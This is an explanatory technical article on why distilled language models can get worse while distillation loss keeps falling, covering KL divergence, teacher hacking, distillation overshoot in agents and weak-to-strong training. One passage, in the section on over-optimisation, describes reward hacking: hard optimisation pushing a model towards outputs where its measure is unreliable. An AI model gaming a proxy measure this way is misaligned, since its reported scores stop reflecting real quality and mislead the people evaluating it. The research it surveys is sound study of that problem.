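# Over-optimisation in model distillation: why judged quality falls while the training loss improves

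## What distillation optimises and what a judge measures

Model distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or preferences of another, the teacher. People usually do this because a small model that behaves much like a large one needs less memory and is cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators on compressing many models into one. Training lowers the distillation loss, which measures how far the student is from the teacher's signal. The student's answers normally improve at first as the loss falls, but if training goes on too long they can get worse while the loss keeps falling, which is called over-optimisation.

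The following training run is invented, but its results are typical of over-optimisation. A developer trains a small chat model, the student, on a larger model's choices between two candidate answers to each training prompt. The developer saves five checkpoints, which are copies of the student at successive points in training, starting before any training. A separate language model, the judge, then compares each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's answers on 400 held-out prompts, which are not used in training. The win rate is the share of these prompts on which the judge prefers the checkpoint's answer.

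| Checkpoint (invented run) | Distillation loss | Win rate against the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 53% |

The win rate begins at 50 per cent because checkpoint 1 is the starting model, so the judge is comparing two answers from the same model. It peaks at 62 per cent at checkpoint 3, then falls to 53 per cent by checkpoint 5, erasing three quarters of the gain. The training loss improves at every checkpoint, so a developer who watched only the loss would release checkpoint 5. With 400 prompts, the standard error on each win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so the first drop after the peak, from 62 to 59 per cent, could easily be chance. The full drop from 62 to 53 per cent, which is 36 prompts, is much harder to explain by chance.

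### Tokens, probabilities and KL divergence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 200-token answer takes 200 predictions, and distillation can compare the student with the teacher at each one.

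Those probabilities carry more information than the text alone. Hinton and his co-authors used the example of an image classifier that, when shown a BMW, gives "garbage truck" a very small probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". The ratio reflects how the classifier generalises. A student that trains only on the teacher's final choices misses this information, which the full set of probabilities would provide.

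The standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes c, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) · log [ P(c) / Q(c) ].

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Forward KL uses the teacher as P, so it averages over the teacher's outputs, while reverse KL uses the student as P and averages over the student's outputs.

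Suppose a sentence can continue with "sofa" or "couch". The teacher gives each word a probability of 0.5, while the student gives "sofa" 0.99 and "couch" 0.01. With natural logarithms:

- Forward KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614
- Reverse KL = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

Forward KL is large because the student almost never writes "couch", which the teacher writes half the time. Reverse KL averages over what the student writes, so this omission has little effect on it. If the two models swap probabilities, so that the teacher is at 0.99 and 0.01 and the student is evenly split, forward KL is 0.637 and reverse KL is 1.614. Reverse KL is now larger because half the student's output is a word the teacher almost never uses.

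Any student can match the teacher exactly when there are only two words to choose from, which brings both forward and reverse KL to zero. The choice of measure matters when the student is too small for an exact match. Forward KL then pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes as mode-covering behaviour, and the result can be too diffuse. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, meaning that the student concentrates on one thing the teacher is likely to write and gives little probability to the alternatives. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) points out that a small student trained with forward KL may put probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, which can produce hallucinations, while mode-seeking measures avoid this but make the answers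 less varied. Which works better seems to depend on the task.

"Sofa" and "couch" are equally good words, so a student that always writes "sofa" has a large KL divergence from this teacher but is no worse to read. KL divergence measures all differences from the teacher, and only some of them make the writing worse. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises training on KL alone because it does not identify which of the teacher's possible answers are most useful for the task.

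### Four sources of training signal

Distillation methods differ in whose text the student trains on and in what the teacher adds to it.

In offline distillation, the student trains on a fixed set of prompts and answers, collected before training starts and usually written by the teacher. This is simple, and the developer can reuse the data. But a student in use has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes, and a fixed set of good answers contains few of those mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares offline distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a beginner rarely reaches.

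In on-policy distillation, the student trains on answers it has written itself, and the teacher scores every token, much as a chess engine might grade each of a learner's own moves. Training can also be partly on-policy. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, mix a fixed dataset with fresh student answers in any proportion. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) adds that an answer from an earlier checkpoint becomes outdated as the student changes. Scoring it again updates the teacher's feedback, but the text is still one the current student might not write.

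In self-distillation, the student sees only the problem, while a teacher built from the same model also sees extra information, such as a worked solution. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the student writes an attempt and the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, supplies next-token probabilities along that attempt without writing its own answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the extra information is an expert demonstration. Besides revealing an answer, the added text may change the teacher's notation, style and tendency to continue or stop, as Ichihara and colleagues note, and the student learns from those changes too.

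In preference distillation, the student trains on two or more answers to the same prompt, along with the teacher's ranking or scores. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) uses a verified answer from the teacher as the preferred one and varies how the rejected one is produced. Some of the methods compared in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) instead sample answers from the student and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. A ranking alone gives the student much less information than token-by-token probabilities. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a win-or-lose label on a whole answer gives little idea of how good the answer is.

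These categories overlap. Self-distillation is often on-policy, and Yu and colleagues turn it into preference distillation by pairing an answer from the better-informed teacher with one from the current student.

The invented run uses preference distillation with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on ranked pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. For each pair, it calculates how much more likely the student makes the preferred answer than the reference model does, and does the same for the rejected answer. It then converts the difference between the two results into a probability that the preferred answer wins, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Before training, the student and the reference model are identical, so the probability is one half and the loss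 is ln 2, or 0.69, as in the first row of the table. A loss of 0.09 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.91.

Loss values are comparable within a run but rarely outside it, because the same number can mean something different under another method. A common loss in offline distillation is cross-entropy, which Song and Zheng write as the forward KL plus the teacher's own entropy. That entropy is fixed and reflects how undecided the teacher is. For the teacher that is evenly split between "sofa" and "couch", it is also 0.69, so a student with a cross-entropy of 0.69 has matched the teacher perfectly.

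### Loss, true quality and judged quality

The distillation loss is the only quantity that the developer can compute exactly at every step. The developer cares about true quality, meaning how well the student's answers serve the training's intended purpose, but usually nobody can observe this directly.

In all machine learning, there is some gap between what training optimises and what the user wants. Hinton and his co-authors say that a training objective should reflect the user's real aim as closely as possible, yet models are usually trained to do well on the training data when the aim is to do well on new data. Distillation can narrow this gap, because a good teacher shows the student how to generalise. But it also trains the student to match the teacher, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks the teacher may be only a proxy for the main objective. The theoretical analysis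 in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) concludes that a student can get closer to the teacher without getting closer to the true task. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always goes with behaviour the teacher would rate as desirable. This guarantees only agreement with the teacher, so its usefulness depends on how good the teacher is.

Judged quality is an estimate, by people or a language model, of true quality on held-out prompts. Its most common form is the win rate, which *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defines as the probability that the judge prefers the student's answer to a comparison model's, averaged over prompts and both models' answers. A developer estimates this average by sampling prompts and answers, collecting verdicts and counting the wins, as in the 400 comparisons above. The paper also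 proves that the only evaluations that respect both the recorded preferences and how often the model produces each answer are win rates, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities.

The proof takes the preferences as given, however, and a win rate always depends on the prompts, the comparison model and the judge. The 62 per cent may change if any of these changes. At checkpoint 5, the student's answers may be very different from the starting model's even though they win only 53 per cent of the time, so that figure doesn't show that the student has nearly returned to where it began.

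### Over-optimisation, undertraining and overfitting

Over-optimisation is further training that improves the training objective while lowering true quality. The idea comes from Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied it to reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, and charted how true quality rises and later falls as training raises the predicted score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that hard optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs on which the measure was never reliable.

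Two more familiar problems, undertraining and overfitting, can produce an equally low score. An undertrained student still has more to learn from the teacher, so further training would help. An overfitted student keeps getting closer to the teacher on its training examples while drifting away from it on new ones. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out data to separate overfitting from teacher hacking, in which the student exploits the teacher's imperfections. A student that is hacking the teacher continues to match it on held-out data too. The same check separates overfitting from over-optimisation in general.

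| If training continues | Loss on training data | Loss on held-out data | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undertraining | falls | falls | rises |
| Overfitting | falls | rises | stalls or falls |
| Over-optimisation | falls | falls | falls |

A developer cannot use a single score to tell these three problems apart. In the invented run, checkpoints 2 and 4 have almost the same win rate, 58 and 59 per cent, but more training improves the student at checkpoint 2 and appears to harm it at checkpoint 4. The training loss does not help either, because all three problems look alike on the training pairs. The developer would need the loss on pairs kept out of training. If that loss rises after checkpoint 3, the student has begun to overfit. If it keeps falling, over-optimisation becomes the more likely explanation, though not a certain one, because the win rate measures only judged quality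 and the judge may be wrong.

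## Imitating an imperfect teacher for too long

A student that copies its teacher more and more closely will eventually copy the teacher's mistakes. This can lower true quality even if every training prompt is new and the judge makes no errors. For this to happen, the teacher must be wrong about something, and the student must learn the wrong part later than the useful part.

### A teacher that lacks part of the target

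Kazuyuki Hara and Hideitsu Hino study the first condition on its own in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*. Their model has a true target t₀, a teacher t and a student s, each a small neural network that turns an input into a single number. Three hidden factors in the input influence the target's output, but only two of them influence the teacher's. A number δ sets how strongly the third factor affects the target. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs.

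The model has two errors, each an average over inputs:

- The imitation error, E(t, s), is half the average of (t − s)².
- The true error, E(t₀, s), is half the average of (t₀ − s)².

The gap, Δ, is the true error minus the imitation error.

Each training step adjusts the student according to t − s, the teacher's output minus the student's. The third factor affects neither output, so it doesn't influence training. Hara and Hino prove that at every step of training, the imitation error is the same whatever δ is, while the true error is strictly larger when δ is larger. Two developers, one with a nearly complete teacher and one with a badly incomplete one, could therefore see identical loss curves.

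The size of the gap follows from a little algebra. Because t₀ − s = (t₀ − t) + (t − s), squaring both sides and averaging gives

Δ = E(t₀, t) + average of (t₀ − t)(t − s),

where E(t₀, t) is the teacher's own error. When the student matches the teacher perfectly, t − s is zero and the last term vanishes. The student's true error then equals the teacher's. In simulations with 12 hidden units in the target and δ at 0.15, the gap was about 0.27, and it hardly changed with the size of the student. A larger student could imitate the teacher better, but no amount of extra capacity would have closed the gap. Measuring Δ requires access to the true target, which developers rarely have, so the paper recommends testing the teacher separately from the distillation run.

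A missing factor sets a minimum for the true error, but it does not by itself make the error rise. A student that starts far from both the teacher and the target can keep improving on the true task until it levels off. Further training would then waste computation without making the student worse.

### Learning the teacher's faults late

An example shows what else a decline in quality requires. Suppose two numbers fully describe how a model behaves. The truth is at (0, 0) and the teacher is at (0, 1), so the teacher is right about the first number and wrong about the second. The student starts at (4, 0), far off on the first number and, by luck, correct on the second.

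Training moves each of the student's coordinates towards the teacher's, at a speed proportional to the distance left. The first coordinate closes at rate 1 and the second at rate 0.1. After time τ the student is at (4e^(−τ), 1 − e^(−0.1τ)), which gives:

- Squared distance to the teacher = 16e^(−2τ) + e^(−0.2τ)
- Squared error to the truth = 16e^(−2τ) + (1 − e^(−0.1τ))²

| Time | Student's position | Squared distance to the teacher | Squared error to the truth |
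| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (4.00, 0.00) | 17.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | (1.47, 0.10) | 2.98 | 2.17 |
| 2 | (0.54, 0.18) | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 3.3 | (0.15, 0.28) | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 10 | (0.00, 0.63) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 20 | (0.00, 0.86) | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 40 | (0.00, 0.98) | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The student's distance to the teacher falls throughout. Its squared error against the truth falls from 16 to about 0.10 near time 3.3, then climbs towards 1, the teacher's squared error. By time 3.3 the student has removed almost all of its error on the first coordinate but has not yet copied most of the teacher's error on the second. From about time 1.4 onwards, the student is closer to the truth than the teacher is.

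The rise depends on the two rates. If they are swapped, so that the student picks up the fault quickly and the useful part slowly, the error falls steadily to 1. If both coordinates approach the teacher's values at the same rate, the error falls to 0.94 and then rises to 1, a change too small to notice in practice. The rise also depends on the starting point, since a student that began at (4, 1) would already share the teacher's fault and have no advantage to lose.

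*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that simple neural networks can behave in the same way. In its model, a very wide student trains on the outputs of a narrower teacher. Each component of the student's function approaches the teacher's version at its own rate, as the two coordinates do, and the student learns the simpler components first. The teacher's errors are mostly in the slower components, near the limit of what its narrow network can represent.

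Without early stopping, this student ends with the same error as its teacher. If training stops at the right time and the target is a single component that the teacher can learn, the student's error is on the order of the square of the teacher's error. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's could be roughly 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. No stopping time can do better than the square. These results apply to formulas that approximate the networks and rest on an assumption the paper does not prove, though its simulations match the formulas closely.

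Targets with several components are harder, because each component may need a different stopping time. In one example with two components, the teacher's error is of order d⁻³, where d is the number of input dimensions. Squaring that error would give d⁻⁶, but the best single stopping time reaches only d⁻⁵. If the teacher cannot represent one of the components at all, stopping early improves on the teacher's error by at most a constant factor, because the student has no other source for that component. This is the same floor as in Hara and Hino's model.

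The student's temporary advantage over its teacher has been observed before, and in some cases the advantage lasts. Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada, in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, analysed a student whose teacher keeps moving around a target too complicated for the teacher to represent. At a learning rate of 0.2 or below, the student's error dropped below the teacher's for a while and then rose back to the same level. At a learning rate of 1.0, it never dropped below the teacher's. In an earlier version of the model, where the student, teacher and target were all linear, the student kept its advantage.

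### Distillation overshoot in agents

The clearest evidence from language models comes from *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). They trained agents, which are models that complete a task over many turns, choosing an action and reading the result in each one. They used on-policy distillation from a larger, frozen teacher, with forward KL as the loss.

The experiments used two student–teacher pairs, each on three benchmarks. The Qwen pair had a 2-billion-parameter student and a 27-billion-parameter teacher, and the Gemma pair had the small E4B model as the student and a 31-billion-parameter teacher. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores described in text, such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table. In WebShop, it finds and buys a product that fits an instruction, and in ScienceWorld it carries out simple science experiments.

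| Student and benchmark | Before training | Teacher | Best checkpoint | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 11.6% | 80.0% | 86.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen, WebShop | 7.9% | 34.1% | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 6.1% | 42.4% | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 16.5% | 68.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemma, WebShop | 27.3% | 38.0% | 44.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 22.6% | 61.1% | 53.9% | 53.9% |

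On ALFWorld, the Gemma student rose from 16.5 to 82.8 per cent, almost 14 points above its teacher, and then fell to 73.7 per cent. The paper calls this pattern distillation overshoot. The final model still beat its teacher, so a developer who tested only the last checkpoint would have reported a success without knowing that the score had dropped nine points from its peak.

The same rise and fall appeared in 9 of 11 runs, which included several variants of on-policy distillation. Gemma was an exception on ScienceWorld, where it never reached its teacher's level and did not decline. The size of the smaller declines is uncertain because picking the best of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the peak, and Qwen's three-point drop on ScienceWorld was measured on only 180 tasks. The larger drops on ALFWorld, measured on 274 tasks with three training runs for each student, are much stronger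 evidence of a decline.

### Repair and erosion

Zhong and colleagues explain overshoot by two effects of the same training, repair and erosion. Repair improves decisions that the student was getting wrong. Erosion is the loss of choices that worked for the student but that the teacher gives a lower probability.

Both effects follow from the gradient of forward KL, which tells the training software how to adjust each token's logit (the raw score behind its probability). Let p(v) be the student's probability for token v and q(v) the teacher's. Apart from a constant, forward KL is −Σ q(u) log p(u), where log p(u) is the logit of u minus the logarithm of a sum over all tokens. Differentiating with respect to the logit of v gives

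p(v) − q(v).

If the student gives a token less probability than the teacher does, this number is negative and training raises the token's logit, while if the student gives it more, training lowers the logit. The expression doesn't depend on whether the student completed the task, so training pushes down a successful departure from the teacher just as it does a mistake.

In one ALFWorld episode, the Qwen student had to heat an apple. At first it gave "go to microwave" a probability of only 0.00009. By the fifteenth update that probability was 0.87 and the student completed the task. Over the same period, the probability of the correct action "heat apple" fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave it only 0.076. The improvement mattered far more than the decline, since the student could not heat anything until it had gone to the microwave.

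The researchers added up the gains and losses in success on each task between checkpoints. From update 5 to its peak at update 15, the Qwen student gained the equivalent of 188.7 tasks and lost 7.3. After the peak, it gained 85.7 and lost 100.7. Training was still repairing mistakes while the overall score fell, so the decline is easy to misread as a sign that the student has stopped learning.

The students got worse mostly on tasks that their teachers usually failed. At their peaks, both students solved 57.4 per cent of these ALFWorld tasks, but by the end of training Qwen solved 30.9 per cent and Gemma 38.8 per cent. On tasks the teachers always solved, the students' success rates stayed close to their peaks.

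Individual actions changed in the same direction. Near Qwen's peak, the researchers selected actions from successful episodes that the teacher strongly disfavoured. Within five updates, the average probability of these actions fell from 0.36 to 0.12, while that of actions the teacher supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89. For each of the 25 tasks that Qwen solved at its peak but no longer solved by the end, the researchers also found the action whose probability fell most. In 22 of these tasks, that probability had at least halved within five updates.

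This last test works backwards from the failures, so it would tend to find an action whose probability had collapsed, whatever the cause. In the lost tasks, the worst-affected action typically became 41 times less likely. In tasks that stayed solved, it became 7 times less likely, and there was usually another way to succeed. This fits the explanation, but it is still a correlation.

### A model with two decisions

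Zhong and colleagues also give a small mathematical model, in which an episode succeeds only if the agent makes two correct decisions. The student's chances of getting them right are p₁ and p₂, so its success rate is p₁p₂, and the teacher's is q₁q₂. Forward-KL training changes each probability at the speed

λ p (1 − p)(q − p),

where λ sets how quickly training affects that decision.

The teacher gets each of the two decisions right with probability 0.83, so it succeeds 0.83² = 68.9 per cent of the time, the same rate as the Gemma teacher on ALFWorld. The student starts with a probability of 0.99 on the first decision and 0.10 on the second, so it succeeds 9.9 per cent of the time. The first decision has λ = 0.025 and the second has λ = 1. The student's probability on the second decision rises almost to 0.83 while its probability on the first is still near 0.99, and success peaks at 82.0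 per cent. The probability on the first decision then falls slowly towards 0.83, and success returns to the teacher's 68.9 per cent, even though forward KL falls throughout training.

Provided that the student starts above the teacher on one decision, below it on the other and below it overall, a sufficient condition for overshoot is

λ₂q₂(1 − q₂) > λ₁q₁(1 − q₁),

which means that, as both decisions get close to the teacher's values, the weak one gets there faster. A student that starts no better than its teacher on either decision cannot overshoot. The researchers chose the two values of λ for illustration and did not estimate them from real runs, so the model shows that repair and erosion are enough to cause overshoot but says little about how large it should be.

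When a model learns many decisions, its performance on them can peak at different points in training. Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld's "Look" tasks, in which the agent examines an object under a lamp, peaked at 74.2 per cent at update 15 and ended at 28.0 per cent. Success on "Clean" tasks peaked at update 25 and fell to 50.0 per cent, while success on "Cool" and "Heat" tasks peaked at update 30 and held its gains. A developer who stopped at update 15 would have kept the peak success rate on "Look" tasks but missed later progress on the others. Choosing a better checkpoint can therefore recover only part of the performance lost to overshoot.

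### Protecting successful choices

The remedy in *Beyond the Teacher* is Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD), which changes the loss only for actions that appear to be at risk of erosion. After each episode, the software records whether the student completed the task. An action qualifies for protection if the episode succeeded and the teacher gives the action a lower probability than the student does. SPOD makes two changes for these actions:

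- It masks the teacher's signal, so the distillation loss for that action is zero.
- It adds a probability floor, which is a penalty that pushes the action's probability back up whenever it is below 0.5.

All other actions, including every action in a failed episode, get ordinary distillation.

The mask removes the direct pull towards the teacher. The floor is there because all the student's decisions depend on the same weights, so an update to one decision can lower the probability of another. The floor works poorly without the mask. In a simplified case with a single decision, the two forces settle at a compromise equal to the square root of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives the action 0.16, the student ends at 0.4, below the intended floor. The experiments agree:

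| Final success on ALFWorld | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.7% | 73.7% |
| Floor only | 84.5% | 72.6% |
| Mask only | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Mask and floor | 91.0% | 88.9% |

Across the three benchmarks, SPOD raised final success by an average of 12.4 points for Qwen and 10.2 for Gemma. In all six settings, its last checkpoint beat the best checkpoint of ordinary distillation. This is the strongest evidence that erosion causes the decline, because removing the teacher's influence on a particular set of actions also removed most of the decline. Switching to reverse KL did not have this effect, and Qwen still fell from a peak of 84.7 per cent on ALFWorld to 82.5.

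Unlike ordinary distillation, SPOD uses whether each episode succeeded, so some of its gain could come from that information alone. Two comparisons suggest this is not the main reason. Adding training on the student's successful actions, while keeping the teacher's signal everywhere, reached only 84.4 per cent for Qwen on ALFWorld. Reinforcement learning from the same success signal averaged 5.5 points below SPOD across the three benchmarks.

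SPOD needs a success signal, which limits where developers can use it. An agent benchmark can check automatically whether the apple is hot and on the side table, but most conversations have no such check. A judge's verdict might take its place, though SPOD depends on the outcome being reliable. The signal also covers the whole episode, so SPOD may protect a useless action that happened to be part of a success.

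Another option is to drop the teacher once it stops helping. *RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines distillation with reinforcement learning on the same kind of agent task. The gap between student and teacher narrowed at first, then widened as reinforcement learning began to favour actions the teacher would not have taken. The method removes the teacher when the gap has stopped shrinking and the student's success rate has reached 90 per cent of the teacher's, and continues with reinforcement learning alone. On ALFWorld, a 3-billion-parameter student trained this way reached 93.8 per cent, 11 points more than when the teacher was kept throughout. The teacher scored 79.7 per cent.

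The gap stopped shrinking anywhere from step 50 to step 90, depending on the model and task, so a fixed schedule would often have been wrong. Zhong and colleagues tried a related rule, which ended training when the student reached its teacher's level. For Qwen on ALFWorld this gave 79.8 per cent, well below the 86.1 per cent peak. But they did no reinforcement learning afterwards, so this is not a fair test of *RetireOPD*.

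### Strong students and weak teachers

In all of these agent experiments, the teacher was at least as large as the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found a similar decline when the teacher was smaller (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). To study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used small models in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those imperfect labels.

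Their main measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of that gap.

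The students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Students trained as reward models usually recovered only about 10 per cent, which is a poor sign for preference distillation from a weak teacher.

When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data (one epoch). The student had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising examples could not explain the fall. The researchers concluded that the student was learning the teacher's errors, and called this overfitting to the weak labels.

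Early stopping helped, but mostly when the researchers used correct labels to choose when to stop. On reward modelling, stopping at the best point according to those labels recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. On the language tasks, it recovered 15 points more than training to the end and 10 points more than stopping according to the weak labels, which implies that stopping by the weak labels gained only about 5 points. The researchers called using correct labels cheating, because a developer who had them would not need a weak teacher.

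Burns and colleagues had more success when they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, including those that contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. It also made early stopping less important. When the student was much larger than the teacher, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop had given a 15-point advantage, and the extra term reduced this to about 5 points. When teacher and student were close in size, the term did little or made results worse.

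Later theory suggests that the need for early stopping depends on the amount of data. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that, when data are abundant, a student can surpass its weak teacher early in training, while its training loss is still high. They add that early stopping is not strictly necessary in their setting, where the student has a finite set of examples. It is essential in theories that let the student train on the teacher's labels for every possible input.

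Better labels can also reduce the problem. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the weak model answers each maths question ten times, and the student trains only on questions where the answers mostly agree. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 student from 75.2 to 80.3 per cent. Filtering too strictly lowered accuracy again, because it removed most of the hard questions. In a second stage, the improved student answered the discarded questions, and training on its more consistent answers brought accuracy to 81.5 per cent. These experiments varied the labels but not the length of training, so they support the idea that bad labels are a cause, but don't show when in training the damage occurs.

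If the student is better than its teacher from the start, ordinary distillation may only make it worse. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, began with a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50 per cent. In the two-coordinate example, this student would start closer to the truth than its teacher, so moving towards the teacher could easily make it worse overall.

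Reinforcement learning had nevertheless raised the small teacher's score from 28.5 to 51.3 per cent, so Feng and colleagues trained the student on that improvement instead of on the teacher's final behaviour. For each token, they took the logarithm of the teacher's probability after reinforcement learning and subtracted the logarithm of its probability before. The difference is positive if reinforcement learning made the token more likely. Training the same student on these differences, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, raised its score from 56.7 to 63.1 per cent.

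*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. It builds a teacher by subtracting one small model's logits from those of a better small model and adding the difference to the logits of the student's starting model. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 51.8 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary distillation from the better small model gave 46.5 per cent, just under that model's own 48.8 per cent.

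The method also worked when both small models were weaker than the student. With ordinary 4-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter models as the pair, the student's average rose from 17.0 to 23.0 per cent. Training lasted only 100 steps, however, so the score might have fallen in a longer run. The difference between two weak models is an imperfect guide to the true task, and Feng and colleagues found that their version tracks accuracy only under certain conditions involving the length of the student's answers and the strength of the penalty on drift.

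## Training repeatedly on the same answers or problems

Some students in Burns and colleagues' experiments got worse before any example was repeated. Most developers repeat examples, because a teacher's answers are expensive to collect and a fixed set is easy to reuse. Repetition can also harm a student, but the effect varies widely. Some students got worse after a few dozen passes over the same answers, while others trained on a single problem for 2,000 updates without any decline.

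### An experiment with a known truth

Developers usually cannot measure how far a student is from the truth, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a model in place of the truth. Their oracle is Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and the experiment treats its answers as correct by definition. This gives the same three parties as in Hara and Hino's model (a target, a teacher and a student), but here all three are working language models. The experiment has three steps:

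1. The oracle answers a set of prompts, and both the teacher and the student train on its answers. They have no other direct contact with the oracle.
2. The teacher answers a much larger set of prompts, and the student trains to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.
3. During this training, the researchers use held-out prompts to measure the student's distance from the teacher and its distance from the oracle.

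The researchers define teacher hacking as training that moves the student closer to the teacher but further from the truth. The name suggests that the student exploits faults in the teacher, but the definition doesn't require this. For example, a student that began closer to the truth than its teacher would easily meet the definition. The researchers considered this case unrealistic and used teachers larger than their students.

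The teachers and students were T5 models with 77 million, 250 million or 800 million parameters. The tasks were summarising news articles (the XSum dataset), translating English into German (WMT-14) and following written instructions (Natural Instructions), with 200,000 to 500,000 training prompts. Training lasted 50 epochs, far longer than usual, to show the long-run effects.

In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote one summary for each of 200,000 articles, and a 250-million-parameter student trained on this fixed set. The researchers plotted the student's distance from the oracle, which represents the truth, against its distance from the teacher, and got a U-shaped curve. The distance from the teacher fell throughout, from about 13 to about 9, while the distance from the oracle fell at first and then grew.

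The rise was at most about 5 per cent, as the whole curve lies between about 18.8 and 19.8 on the oracle axis. KL divergence also counts harmless differences in wording, and nobody judged the summaries, so a reader might not have noticed the decline. However, the distance from the oracle also rose on the other two tasks, and when the researchers replaced forward KL with reverse KL or with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to both.

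It is harder to say how much of this was ordinary overfitting. With the 800-million-parameter model as teacher, the 77-million-parameter student's distance from the teacher rose slightly on held-out prompts, which the researchers classed as overfitting. With the 250-million-parameter teacher, the distance levelled off, which they classed as teacher hacking. In these two runs, the distinction depends on whether a noisy curve is flat or rising slightly, though it is clear in principle. Memorising the fixed answers may well have contributed to both results.

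### Fresh answers and varied prompts

Tiapkin and colleagues then repeated the main experiment with fresh answers. Each time a prompt came up, either the teacher or the current student wrote a new summary. Nearly all of the 10 million summaries the student trained on over 50 epochs were therefore different, whereas a fixed set would have repeated the same 200,000 summaries 50 times.

Training on fresh answers from either model prevented the rise. The student's distance from the oracle kept falling, to about 17, whereas with fixed answers it never went much below 18.8. The student also ended closer to the teacher, at about 7 instead of 9. Only the training loss was better with fixed answers, because the student trained on the same summaries repeatedly.

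Only some of the answers need to be fresh. When the student generated 10 per cent of the training batches and the rest came from the fixed set, the distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising. When half the batches were fresh, there was no sign of teacher hacking.

Generating text during training is slow, so the researchers also tried to improve a fixed training set. They kept its size the same but used half as many prompts with two answers each, or a fifth as many with five answers each. The training loss and the distance from the teacher barely changed, but the distance from the oracle grew as the number of prompts fell. This also happened with instruction following but not with translation, possibly because the translation prompts were short sentences with little variety to lose.

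Enlarging the training set by collecting two or three answers to every prompt brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on different prompts first, and collect extra answers once there are no more prompts to add.

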